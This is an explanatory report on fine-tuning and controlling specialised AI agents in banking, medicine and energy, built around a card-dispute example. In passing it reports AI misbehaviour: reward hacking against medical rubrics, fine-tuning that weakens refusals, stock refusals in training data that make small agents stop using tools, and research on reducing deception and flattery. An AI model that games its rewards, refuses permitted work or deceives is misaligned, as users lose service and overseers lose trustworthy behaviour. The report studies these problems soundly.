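# Fine-tuning and governing specialised AI agents in finance, health and energy

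## What is a domain-specific AI agent, and what does controlling one mean?

A domain-specific AI agent is software that uses a general AI model to carry out tasks in one field, such as banking, medicine or power grid operation. Unlike a simple chatbot, it can pursue a task over several steps and use tools such as a payment system or a patient record. Banks, health services and energy companies have begun to give agents regulated work, such as refunding a customer, renewing a prescription or preparing an operation on the grid. A mistake in this work can break the law as well as cost money, so a firm that uses an agent for it needs to control the agent and be able to prove to an inspector that the agent is under control.

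### From a language model to an agent

Almost every current agent is built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then train it further to follow requests and give useful answers. To write a reply, the model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. By itself, the model cannot look up an account or transfer money.

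Tools fill that gap. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and a description. When a task needs one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. It might contain the name of a function for looking up transactions, an account number and a range of dates. Ordinary software outside the model checks the request, runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer. An agent is this loop, running until the task is done or something stops it. Because the model only proposes actions and other software performs them, a firm can check each action before the software runs it.

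Suppose a bank uses an agent for the everyday task of handling disputed card payments. The agent reads a customer's complaint, checks the transactions and may credit the customer up to $500 without human approval. It sends larger claims, and any claim it would reject, to the bank's disputes staff. Handing a case to a qualified person is called escalation.

A general model's training covers a good deal about card disputes but nothing about this particular bank. The easiest remedy is to add instructions before every case that set out the agent's role and its limits. Staff can rewrite them in minutes, and the model will usually follow them, though nobody can guarantee that it always will. With retrieval, software also searches the bank's own documents for passages relevant to the case, such as the current disputes policy, and adds them to the model's input. When the policy changes, the bank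 replaces the document.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on material from one field. Methods range from adding a small set of new weights to adjusting all the old ones. The bank might train on several thousand past disputes and the decisions experienced staff made on them. Unlike instructions and retrieval, which leave the purchased model unchanged, fine-tuning produces a different model. The change can affect every case, including kinds of case that were not in the training examples, and nobody can tell what has changed just by looking at the new weights. Most firms that fine-tune also keep using instructions and retrieval.

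### What makes an industry regulated

An online shoe shop can let an agent hand out refunds and write off the loss if the agent makes a mistake. A bank has less freedom because it needs a licence, a supervisor can inspect its work, named people are accountable for its conduct, and it must keep records. Hospitals and nuclear operators work under versions of these four conditions.

Software companies, as well as banks, may need a licence for what their AI agents do. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, published its expectations for agents. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dividing line is whether an agent only gives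 information or also acts. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

That same month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI in ordinary banking work, including payments and customer service. OCC (2026) lists topics including permitted use, human oversight, monitoring and auditability. The FCA relies on its existing rules for senior managers to hold named people accountable, and plans no extra regulations for AI. The duty to keep records predates these measures. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, requires banks to keep evidence of their compliance for at least two years.

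### Five parts of control

Controllability is a firm's ability to limit what an agent may do, predict how it will behave, stop it, correct it and reconstruct what it did. A firm may have some of these abilities without the others.

If the bank only writes the $500 ceiling into the instructions, the model might not follow it, but payment software that rejects any larger credit enforces the ceiling whatever text the model produces. A permission is a limit of this kind, which software outside the model enforces on the data an agent can read or the actions it can take. Permissions block only what someone thought to make them block. The bank would also want a daily limit on total credits, because a thousand mistaken credits of $180 would each pass under the ceiling and come to $180,000.

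To predict the agent's behaviour, the bank tests it before launch to learn roughly how often it will err and whether it will treat similar complaints alike. To stop the agent, the bank needs a switch that cuts its access to the payment system and someone with the authority to use it at any hour. Correcting an error means both putting the customer's account right and changing the agent so that the error does not recur. To reconstruct a case, the bank needs a decision trace, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, the model version, the tool calls, the rules applied, the output and anything a human did. Asking the model afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute, because its answer is newly generated text and may not match what happened.

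Predicting what an agent will do depends mainly on its training. Correcting it depends on both its training and the software and organisation around it. Limiting it, stopping it and reconstructing what it did depend mostly on that software and organisation.

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a design proposal by an independent researcher, describes how an agent can fail even when its model works as it should. It imagines a customer-support agent in a regulated firm that may retrieve a superseded policy, use a tool with wider access than the employee it is helping, skip an approval, or leave logs too poor to reconstruct the case. Sure concludes that trust belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone. The paper reports no measurements, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how common such failures are compared with simple misreadings by the model. Still, the basic point follows from how tool calls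 work, since better training will not repair a missing log.

Banks used to be able to take much of this for granted. Sharma (2026), writing from Citigroup's model-risk management in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, pointed out that the 2011 US guidance on bank models assumed stable parameters and decisions that someone could retrace. Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Sharma worries about systems that keep learning while in use. A typical language-model agent's weights stay fixed between updates, but its behaviour can still change when someone edits the instructions, a new document enters the search index, or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

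### One dispute, step by step

Suppose that on Monday, March 2, 2026, a customer writes to the bank through its app. Her latest statement shows a $180 card payment that she did not make, at the till of an electronics shop in a city she has never visited.

The agent first has to establish which kind of card she used, because debit cards fall under Regulation E and credit cards under Regulation Z, and the two rules do not cover the same complaints. Regulation Z, as published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers disputes over goods that did not arrive as agreed. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve, does not include such disputes in its list of debit-card errors. She used a debit card, so Regulation E applies.

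The bank already has a legal duty before the agent calls any tool. A message counts as a notice of error if it reaches the bank within 60 days of the statement, lets the bank identify the customer and her account, and indicates why she believes there is an error. Her message meets these conditions, so the bank's deadline started running on March 2, whether or not the agent recognised it as a notice of error. A customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through does not trigger a deadline, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. Telling these two kinds of message apart is the sort of task language models do well, but it is also where mistakes are hardest to notice. If the agent files her complaint as a routine question, no money moves and no permission check stops the agent, so the deadline passes without any warning.

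The bank must begin investigating promptly. It may ask her for a signed statement but may not wait for it, and Benton applies the same principle to a police report or a prior complaint to the shop. So if someone at the bank told the agent to collect a police report before opening a case, the agent would break the rule by following that instruction.

The agent then uses its tools to pull her transaction history, compare the shop's location with her home and usual spending area, and request the sales receipt. The investigation must be reasonable. For a payment at a shop terminal, the CFPB commentary requires the bank to verify the information transmitted when the payment was made. Even if a bank has no agreement with the recipient, it may not stop at the payment instruction if its other records on that account could help. Permissions can therefore be too tight as well as too loose, because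 an agent with access to only the payment record could not carry out a lawful investigation.

Say the history shows that someone used her card in her home town forty minutes before the disputed payment. The agent concludes that the payment was unauthorised and credits $180. The bank has one business day from that finding to correct the account and refund any fees it charged because of the error. It must tell her the result within three business days of finishing the investigation.

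The bank could have skipped the investigation, because it may correct an error as the customer alleges it, provided it meets the other requirements. An over-generous agent mostly costs the bank money, but the law is stricter about refusals. When a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank must either prove that she authorised it or treat it as unauthorised. If it refuses her claim, it must also explain why in writing and tell her that she has the right to request the documents it relied on. The $500 ceiling does not prevent wrongful refusals, which is a good reason to make the agent escalate refusals.

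If the evidence is mixed, the case goes into a queue for the disputes staff. The bank has ten business days, until March 16, to investigate. To take longer, it must provisionally credit her by that date with the full amount plus any interest, though it may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing that an unauthorised payment occurred. It must tell her about the credit within two business days and let her spend the money. The bank then has until May 31, 90 days after her notice, because this was a debit-card payment at a shop terminal; the usual limit is 45 days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that Federal Reserve examiners have found investigations that ran past ten days with no provisional credit, and credits that left out the interest. A timer in ordinary software would prevent most of these errors, and the bank has no reason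 to leave the counting to a language model.

If the staff's final decision is to refuse her claim and take back the provisional credit, the bank must notify her. For five business days, it must also honour her cheques and preauthorised transfers, without overdraft fees, if the provisional credit would have covered them. She may then ask for the documents, so if the agent gathered the evidence in March, the bank must still be able to find it in June.

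### Saving work while answering for it

The agent saves work only if it acts without approval, but the bank is still legally responsible for every action the agent takes. If an employee approves each credit before it takes effect (known as human-in-the-loop), they must read the complaint and look at the transactions, which removes much of the saving. An employee who clicks "approve" without looking saves time but provides very little oversight.

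*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that, under the British statement, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they build it or buy it from a supplier. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls the risks require, in real time and under stress. A worldwide survey of financial firms found unresolved friction with vendors over accountability but also placed liability with the firms, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

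A middle course is human-on-the-loop control, in which a person watches the agent work and has the authority and practical means to step in. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do before the person intervenes. The US framework for bank examiners reflects this. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies now use for AI of any ability.) By these criteria, the same model might count as low-risk when it drafts a reply for an employee and as high-risk when it refuses refunds by itself.

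So far, financial firms have mostly kept the decision with people. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, has the most detailed figures, which DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. 46% used agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Even with its $500 limit, the card-dispute agent would have more autonomy than the agents at nearly all of these firms.

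These results cover only finance, and the regulators present them as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. The worldwide figure looks lower. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms were already experimenting with agents in April 2026, though experimenting can mean very little. In the British survey, outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Although 94% of the firms in the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, DIGIT reported that only around half monitored their systems continuously, and only around half reviewed them periodically.

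## How is a model fine-tuned for finance, health or energy, and what does it gain?

A firm can train a general model further on ordinary documents from its field, on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on tasks that software or experts can grade. Developers often use two or three of these methods, one after another. Such training can make a small model far better at a narrow task, but it has much less often produced models that beat the best general ones.

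### Documents and worked examples

Continued pretraining applies the model's original training method to documents from one field. It needs a lot of text but no labels. As the weights adapt to the new material, the model can lose earlier abilities, so developers usually mix in some general text. In *BioMamba*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on a mixture of 80% abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 20% web text and Wikipedia.

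Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs, each with an input and the answer the developer wants, such as a past card dispute and the decision staff made on it. Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss, which is a sum over every fragment of every correct answer:

loss = −Σ log p(correct fragment | input and answer so far)

If the model gives the fragment in the training example a probability of 0.5, that fragment adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The loss does not measure whether the staff were right, so if they used to wait for a police report before opening a case, which Regulation E does not allow, the model will learn to do the same.

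### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and leaves the firm with another full-sized model to store for each task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For an original matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. r is called the rank, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original count.

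The product of B and A is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it to W₀ can change every entry. But the changes are restricted, because every row of the product is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. The method relies on such restricted changes being enough to adapt a model to a field. Developers normally start B at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A firm can store A and B separately from the base model, keep several such adapters for it, and remove an adapter to get the original back.

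### Better and worse answers

Worked examples show a model good answers but never bad ones. Preference training supplies both. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer collects pairs of answers to the same input and marks the better one. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β[Δ − Δref])

Here Δ is the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Δref is the same difference in a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start the two differences are equal, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising Δ by 20 raises σ to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. A larger β makes the loss level off at a smaller increase in Δ, which tends to keep the model closer to the frozen copy.

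In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire precautions overload a grid. In dangerous fire weather, utilities shut down lines that might start a wildfire, which can overload the remaining lines. Switching off up to three more can sometimes relieve the overload. An optimisation program can work out which ones, but slowly. Chehade and Zhu ran the program in advance on simulated shutoffs in a standard test grid and trained the model to reproduce its choices in a fixed format. They had 200 scenarios in all, including those held back for testing.

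The optimisation program used simplified physics that leaves out voltage. For the second stage, the researchers had the trained model propose several plans for each scenario and ran a fuller simulation of each plan. They then made 440 pairs, each matching a plan that kept voltages close to normal with one that did clearly worse.

Before fine-tuning, the model's plans failed the fuller simulation in half of the scenarios. Both fine-tuned versions failed in less than 10%. DPO also improved typical voltages over supervised fine-tuning alone, although the worst cases stayed bad. But an ordinary neural network with a single hidden layer, trained on the same examples, failed least often, though it occasionally picked very expensive plans. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning helps a language model with this task, but not that the task needs one. Software checks every plan before use and rejects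 any that breaks the format, switches an unavailable line or exceeds the limit of three.

### Marked attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try each task several times. Each attempt's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a dosage calculation are right, each right attempt counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, each counts zero and the model learns nothing, which is a good reason to train it on some worked examples first.

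Reinforcement learning suits tasks where software can check the answer. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to raise the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 9.74% to 41.26% on a test of medical calculations. GPT-4, which had no training on the task, scored 37.92%. Training the small model on about 2,000 worked examples beforehand raised its score further.

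A finance study found a similar result on a harder kind of task. *FinAgentBench* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the right type of company filing for an investor's question, and then the right passage inside it. Reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's o4-mini from 0.758 to 0.808 on choosing the filing, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and from 0.345 to 0.371 on choosing the passage. Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.783 and 0.419 without this training. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different portions of the data, but it suggests that training closed the gap between the models on choosing the filing and left most of it on the harder step of choosing the passage.

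An agent also has to learn when the evidence is too poor to support an answer. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) trained agents to answer questions from health records, some deliberately noisy. Agents trained only on clean records made successful tool calls on 59.6% of the noisy questions but completed only 1.1%. A firm that judged such an agent by its successful tool calls would badly overrate it. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy cases helped. A version trained further with reinforcement learning beat its base model on all five outside tests, though its success on the hardest stayed low.

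Many health questions have no single right answer for software to check, so experts can write a rubric, a list of things that earn or lose an answer points, and another language model can use it to mark the answers. The best-known set is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Few firms could pay for rubrics on that scale, but *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaced rubrics for individual cases with more general, reusable ones and got competitive results at much lower cost. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a mid-sized open model marked its own answers to the easier part of HealthBench during training, and then beat OpenAI's o3 on the hard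 part.

That result deserves some suspicion, because a model can learn to collect points without giving better advice, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied the problem in medical training and found the same patterns, in weaker form, on HealthBench. A hospital that trains a model against a rubric should also have doctors judge the results without using the rubric.

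### EnergyGPT

Few papers document the whole process as fully as *Towards EnergyGPT* (Chebbi and Kolade, 2025). Chebbi and Kolade, engineers at Fitila Technologies, a small Chicago company, adapted Meta's open model Llama 3.1-8B to the energy sector. The model has 8 billion weights.

The training data came mainly from about 40,000 scientific papers, totalling 1.8 billion text fragments. It also included energy-related documents from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Removing low-quality and duplicate documents left about 94 million from the Pile, and a search then selected 133,000 that were close in meaning to a list of energy topics. General text made up 1.4% of the final mixture, to limit how much the model forgot of its earlier training.

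Chebbi and Kolade call their method supervised fine-tuning, though it is close to continued pretraining. Software, not people, made the roughly 732,000 training pairs by cutting each document into passages and using some as the input and the next ones as the answer. They trained one version by adjusting all 8 billion weights, which took about six days on four A100 processors. They trained the other with LoRA, at rank 32 and α 32, which meant training 10.5 million weights, or 0.13% of the model.

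The test had 476 questions: 233 multiple-choice, 100 true-or-false and 143 open-ended. Two human experts and eleven language models first scored the same 118 answers on seven criteria, to test whether a model could mark the open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the experts, differing by 1.1 points out of 10 on average, while GPT-4 differed by almost 2.9. GPT-4.1 mini was best at ranking the answers but scored correctness about 1.7 points too high, because it gave high marks to fluent answers that contained invented numbers. Chebbi and Kolade therefore had humans score all 143 open answers and used the two better models only as a cross-check.

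| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | EnergyGPT, all weights | EnergyGPT, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions: factual and technical quality (0–10) | 3.83 | 4.76 | 4.03 |
| Open questions: quality of communication (0–10) | 4.26 | 6.17 | 5.47 |
| Multiple choice | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| True or false | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Both versions improved much more in how they explained things than in factual accuracy. LoRA's factual gain of about 0.2 points could be due to chance. LoRA did slightly better than full training on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the answer. Full training helped more when the model had to produce the facts itself, but the fully trained model still scored less than half marks.

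EnergyGPT put the world's energy consumption in 2022 at 5.6 trillion terawatt-hours, tens of millions of times too high, and confused the contents of two successive five-year plans. Llama made similar and often worse mistakes.

The comparison also favoured EnergyGPT, because Chebbi and Kolade tested it only against the Llama model they started from. That model had no training in following instructions, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. They did not compare EnergyGPT with a larger general model or with one that could search the same 40,000 papers, though a utility choosing a system would want both comparisons.

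### Do specialised models beat general ones?

*BloombergGPT* (2023) introduced a model with 50.6 billion weights that Bloomberg, the financial data company, had trained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of what such specialisation gains. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, they compared the model's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models. On multi-turn questions about financial reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 also did better at classifying headlines and judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT did better only at picking out names in financial agreements, where it scored 61 to GPT-4's 57.

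Yet a much older and simpler statistical method scored 83 on those names after training on similar agreements, but 17 after training on general text. On headlines, a small fine-tuned model scored 95 and GPT-4 scored 86. So when a task has fixed labels and plenty of good examples, a small model can easily outperform a large one, as long as later cases resemble those examples.

Health has shown the same pattern more recently. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* found that a model with 0.1 billion weights, trained on one hospital's data, sorted patients' requests better than a general model and a medical model with 7 billion weights each. The comparison favours the small model because the other two had never seen the hospital's categories, but a hospital buying a triage system faces the same choice, since models trained elsewhere won't have seen its categories either. *Auditing frontier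 general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest general models kept getting better at clinical reasoning. They still had trouble extracting exact passages in a strict format, though the gap was narrowing.

Broad medical training has done less well. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's own training questions, the medical models did 1.6% better on average than the general ones on textbook knowledge, but not reliably better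 on clinical notes.

Jeong and colleagues explain why developers had reported much better results. Some developers never compared their model with its own base. Others used the same prompt for every model, although a prompt that suits one may handicap another. Some did not check whether a difference could be due to chance. The advantage has also shrunk as base models have improved. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found moderate gains from medical training on top of Llama 2 and almost none on top of Llama 3, whose original training probably already covered much of the same medicine.

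The best counterexample is MedGemma, a set of medical models that Google built from its general Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version with 4 billion weights scored 64.1% on medical exam questions, against 52.4% for Gemma 3 at the same size. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 93.3%. The gains were bigger with images. On chest X-rays from a source not used in training, the small MedGemma scored 48.1, Gemma 3 scored 32.6 and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0. General models probably see fewer medical images than medical text in training, so specialised training can add more. These are Google's own tests, and newer general models have replaced the ones MedGemma was compared with.

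Models with similar exam scores can also differ in how well they use a document they are given, which matters for an agent. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on health questions paired with a correct or an incorrect document. Llama 3.1-8B and its medically trained version, Meditron3-8B, had similar exam scores. With the correct document, Meditron3 answered 91.1% of the questions correctly and Llama 70.0%, which is worse than answering "no" every time (73.5%). Meditron3 also resisted incorrect documents better. A second medical model gained from correct documents too, but incorrect ones misled it more often than its base model. GPT-4o, a general model, beat all the small models with a correct document, at 97.5%.

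### Retrieval and agent tasks

Retrieval can add to what fine-tuning achieves. *A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025) tested FinGPT, an open model fine-tuned for finance. FinGPT scored 65.2% alone and 72.9% when other software retrieved textbook passages and a second step criticised its drafts. GPT-4o mini, a cheap general model, scored 69.9% with the same help and no fine-tuning, so retrieval and criticism improved scores more than fine-tuning did. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four finance models with their base models on a harder test of accounting data in three languages, and also found limited gains from fine-tuning.

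An agent's performance depends largely on how long its task is. *AgentFloor* (2026) ran 16 open models and GPT-5 through more than 16,000 trials. The best open model, with no more than 32 billion weights, matched GPT-5 overall and did well on short, structured tool use. GPT-5 did better on plans that had to respect constraints over many steps, though neither model was reliable on them. Medical training did not remove this limit. In simulated consultations where the model had to question a patient and order tests, the larger MedGemma outperformed its base model, but the small one struggled to follow the instructions at all.

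Fine-tuning can improve how a model uses tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained adapters on tasks in which each tool declares whether it reads, changes or deletes data. On tasks like those in training, the scores of three small models rose from 4–25% to 69–99%. On a separate general test of longer tool use, the score rose only from 21.9 to 26.6. They also found that popular public training sets contain stock refusals that teach a small model to stop calling tools. Those refusals cut accuracy on one test from 88.0% to 31.4%, and removing them restored most of the lost accuracy. A bank that trains an agent on such a dataset could find that it refuses to look up transactions.

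In August 2026, *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared complete finance agents on 220 investor questions. An in-house system from Samaya, a finance AI firm, came first with 56%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an open-source setup at 49.2% and the open model Kimi K3 at 46.4%. The study found that the software around the model strongly affected both quality and cost, so the scores don't show how much of Samaya's lead, if any, came from fine-tuning.

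Doctors are having a similar argument about finished products. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the specialised medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence objected that the general models had trained on the answers to public test questions and accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, which they deny. The objection about training does not apply to the most persuasive part of the study, in which doctors compared answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing their source. Fluent writing may have helped the general models there, however. A later study favoured OpenEvidence, but the company had helped to run it and paid the doctors who marked the answers. Neither side has shown that patients do better with the tools it favours.

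### Reasons to fine-tune anyway

A firm can have good reasons to use a specialised model that scores lower than the best general one. According to Sellergren and colleagues, the firm can freeze and document such a model, run it locally or offline at lower cost, and fully control how to adapt it. They accept that a larger general model may be the better choice for anyone who needs none of these advantages.

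A hospital or utility that runs a model on its own computers can keep sensitive records on site. Chebbi and Kolade ran EnergyGPT this way, on a machine with four processors, and logged each project's use. Test results stay meaningful when the model's version is fixed. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that some suppliers' model names end in "latest" and refer to the current version, so a bank's earlier tests may not apply to the model it now runs.

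Neither advantage strictly comes from fine-tuning, however. Any firm can download an open general model, run it locally and never update it. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), an unmodified Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.24% on financial questions with retrieval, ahead of an older fine-tuned specialist at 61.24%. And a firm that fine-tunes through a supplier's service, as Chehade and Zhu did with OpenAI's, normally leaves the weights with the supplier. But fine-tuning can let a firm use a much smaller model.

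Using a smaller model can save a lot of money. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. The same researchers estimated that small models could replace larger ones for 40% to 70% of the calls in three open agent systems. For the card-dispute agent, a small model could sort the messages while a larger one handled cases with mixed evidence. But the bank has to pay for preparing examples and testing the fine-tuned model, and pay again whenever it wants a newer base model. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training and may bring new legal duties.

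The clearest benefit of fine-tuning is consistent format and terminology. A bank can describe its complaint codes and letter templates in the instructions for every case, but a model will usually learn them more reliably from training on several thousand examples, and the instructions can then be shorter. EnergyGPT's results fit this well, since training improved its explanations far more than its factual accuracy.

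### What fine-tuning cannot supply

A fine-tuned model reflects the state of its field when the training material was collected. A bank that trained a compliance model in March 2026 would have trained it on the 2011 US guidance on bank models, which regulators replaced the following month. Retraining could correct this, but replacing a document the agent retrieves is quicker, and staff can check which version it used. Chebbi and Kolade accept that the same limitation makes EnergyGPT poorly suited to regulations, market conditions and policy commitments.

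Facts about one customer are even less suited to training. The $180 payment in the card dispute was made after the bank trained its model, so the agent has to look it up. Training on old customer records would not help with this customer's case, and could lead the model to repeat another customer's details. An agent has to use tools to get a customer's balance, a patient's current medicines or the present load on a power line when it makes a decision.

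Training also does not guarantee correct answers, and it cannot replace a permission such as the $500 ceiling. EnergyGPT does not check its numbers against any outside tool. Chebbi and Kolade plan to add retrieval and numerical checks. For safety-critical work, they advise using the model only to support decisions, under expert supervision.

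## Does fine-tuning make an agent easier or harder to control?

Fine-tuning can make an agent easier or harder to control. It can teach the agent to refuse, to cite the rule it relies on and to hand over cases it should not decide. It can also weaken refusals the original developer trained into the model, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Both effects change how well a firm can predict and correct the agent's behaviour, but they don't change its permissions, such as the $500 ceiling.

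### Training an agent to hand over a case

The bank can write some escalation rules in advance, such as sending every refusal to the disputes staff. Other cases are hard to define, such as a complaint that hints a relative is pressing the customer to make it, or a question that is really a request for legal advice. Experienced staff recognise many of these cases, and if the bank has recorded which ones they passed on, it can train an agent on those records.

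Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, proposes a way to score this skill. The agent in the study answers questions about British financial rules and can take four actions: search the rules, cite a provision, answer, or escalate. Sarkar drew up 16 principles from the FCA's Handbook, in four groups. The first group, financial ethics, includes fair treatment and suitable advice. The second, regulatory compliance, covers accuracy, completeness, up-to-date rules and proper sources. The third, professional responsibility, includes knowing the limits of one's competence, admitting uncertainty and referring people to specialists. The fourth deals with harm, bias and explainability.

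The reward for each attempt is

R = w₁C + w₂P − λV

C is the average of four checks: whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer's wording overlaps with them, whether the answer follows the required format, and whether the agent's decision to escalate or not matched the task's label. P scores the answer against a sample of the principles, with 1.0 for each principle met, 0.6 for each partly met and 0.3 for each not met. V is 1 if the agent breaks a hard rule and 0 otherwise. The w's and λ set how much each part counts.

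The label makes escalation trainable because software can compare it with what the agent did. But escalation counts for only a quarter of C, so a well-cited, well-formatted answer to a question that should have gone to a person still scores 0.75 out of 1 on C, before any penalty. A bank that cared most about escalation would have to give it more weight.

The labels are also rather easy. Sarkar generated the questions that call for escalation from five templates: requests to structure someone's taxes, demands for a guarantee, requests to predict what a regulator will do, requests for a legal opinion, and questions citing nonexistent rules. No compliance professional checked the labels. In a real bank, two experienced people might disagree about whether a case needed a specialist, and the reward would depend on whose opinion became the label.

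The study includes a training method, but it is mainly a way of measuring agents. Its clearest result came from a simple word-matching agent with no training. Software outside the agent blocked answers without citations and forced escalation when certain principles applied. On 12 tasks, this raised the share of necessary escalations the agent made from 0 to 0.67 and cut the rate of unsafe actions from 0.33 to 0.08.

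Sarkar then ran two small training pilots on a model with 3 billion weights, testing it on eight tasks. Preference training for better answers appeared to lower the share of necessary escalations the model made from 1.0 to 0.5 in the first pilot, and to raise it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. Training aimed at escalation made no measurable difference. About a quarter of the tasks were designed to require escalation, so each change probably came from a single task. The outside software never intervened in either pilot, because the model cited something every time it answered. Sarkar concludes that pilots this small cannot separate the effect of training from chance, so the study does not show that training teaches an agent to escalate.

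There is better evidence that training can reduce a fault once someone has a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The agents tried each method for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general ability. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and in larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well than the agents. However, all ten faults already had public tests, whereas a bank would have to build its own test for wrongly handled card disputes.

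### Harmless data can weaken refusals

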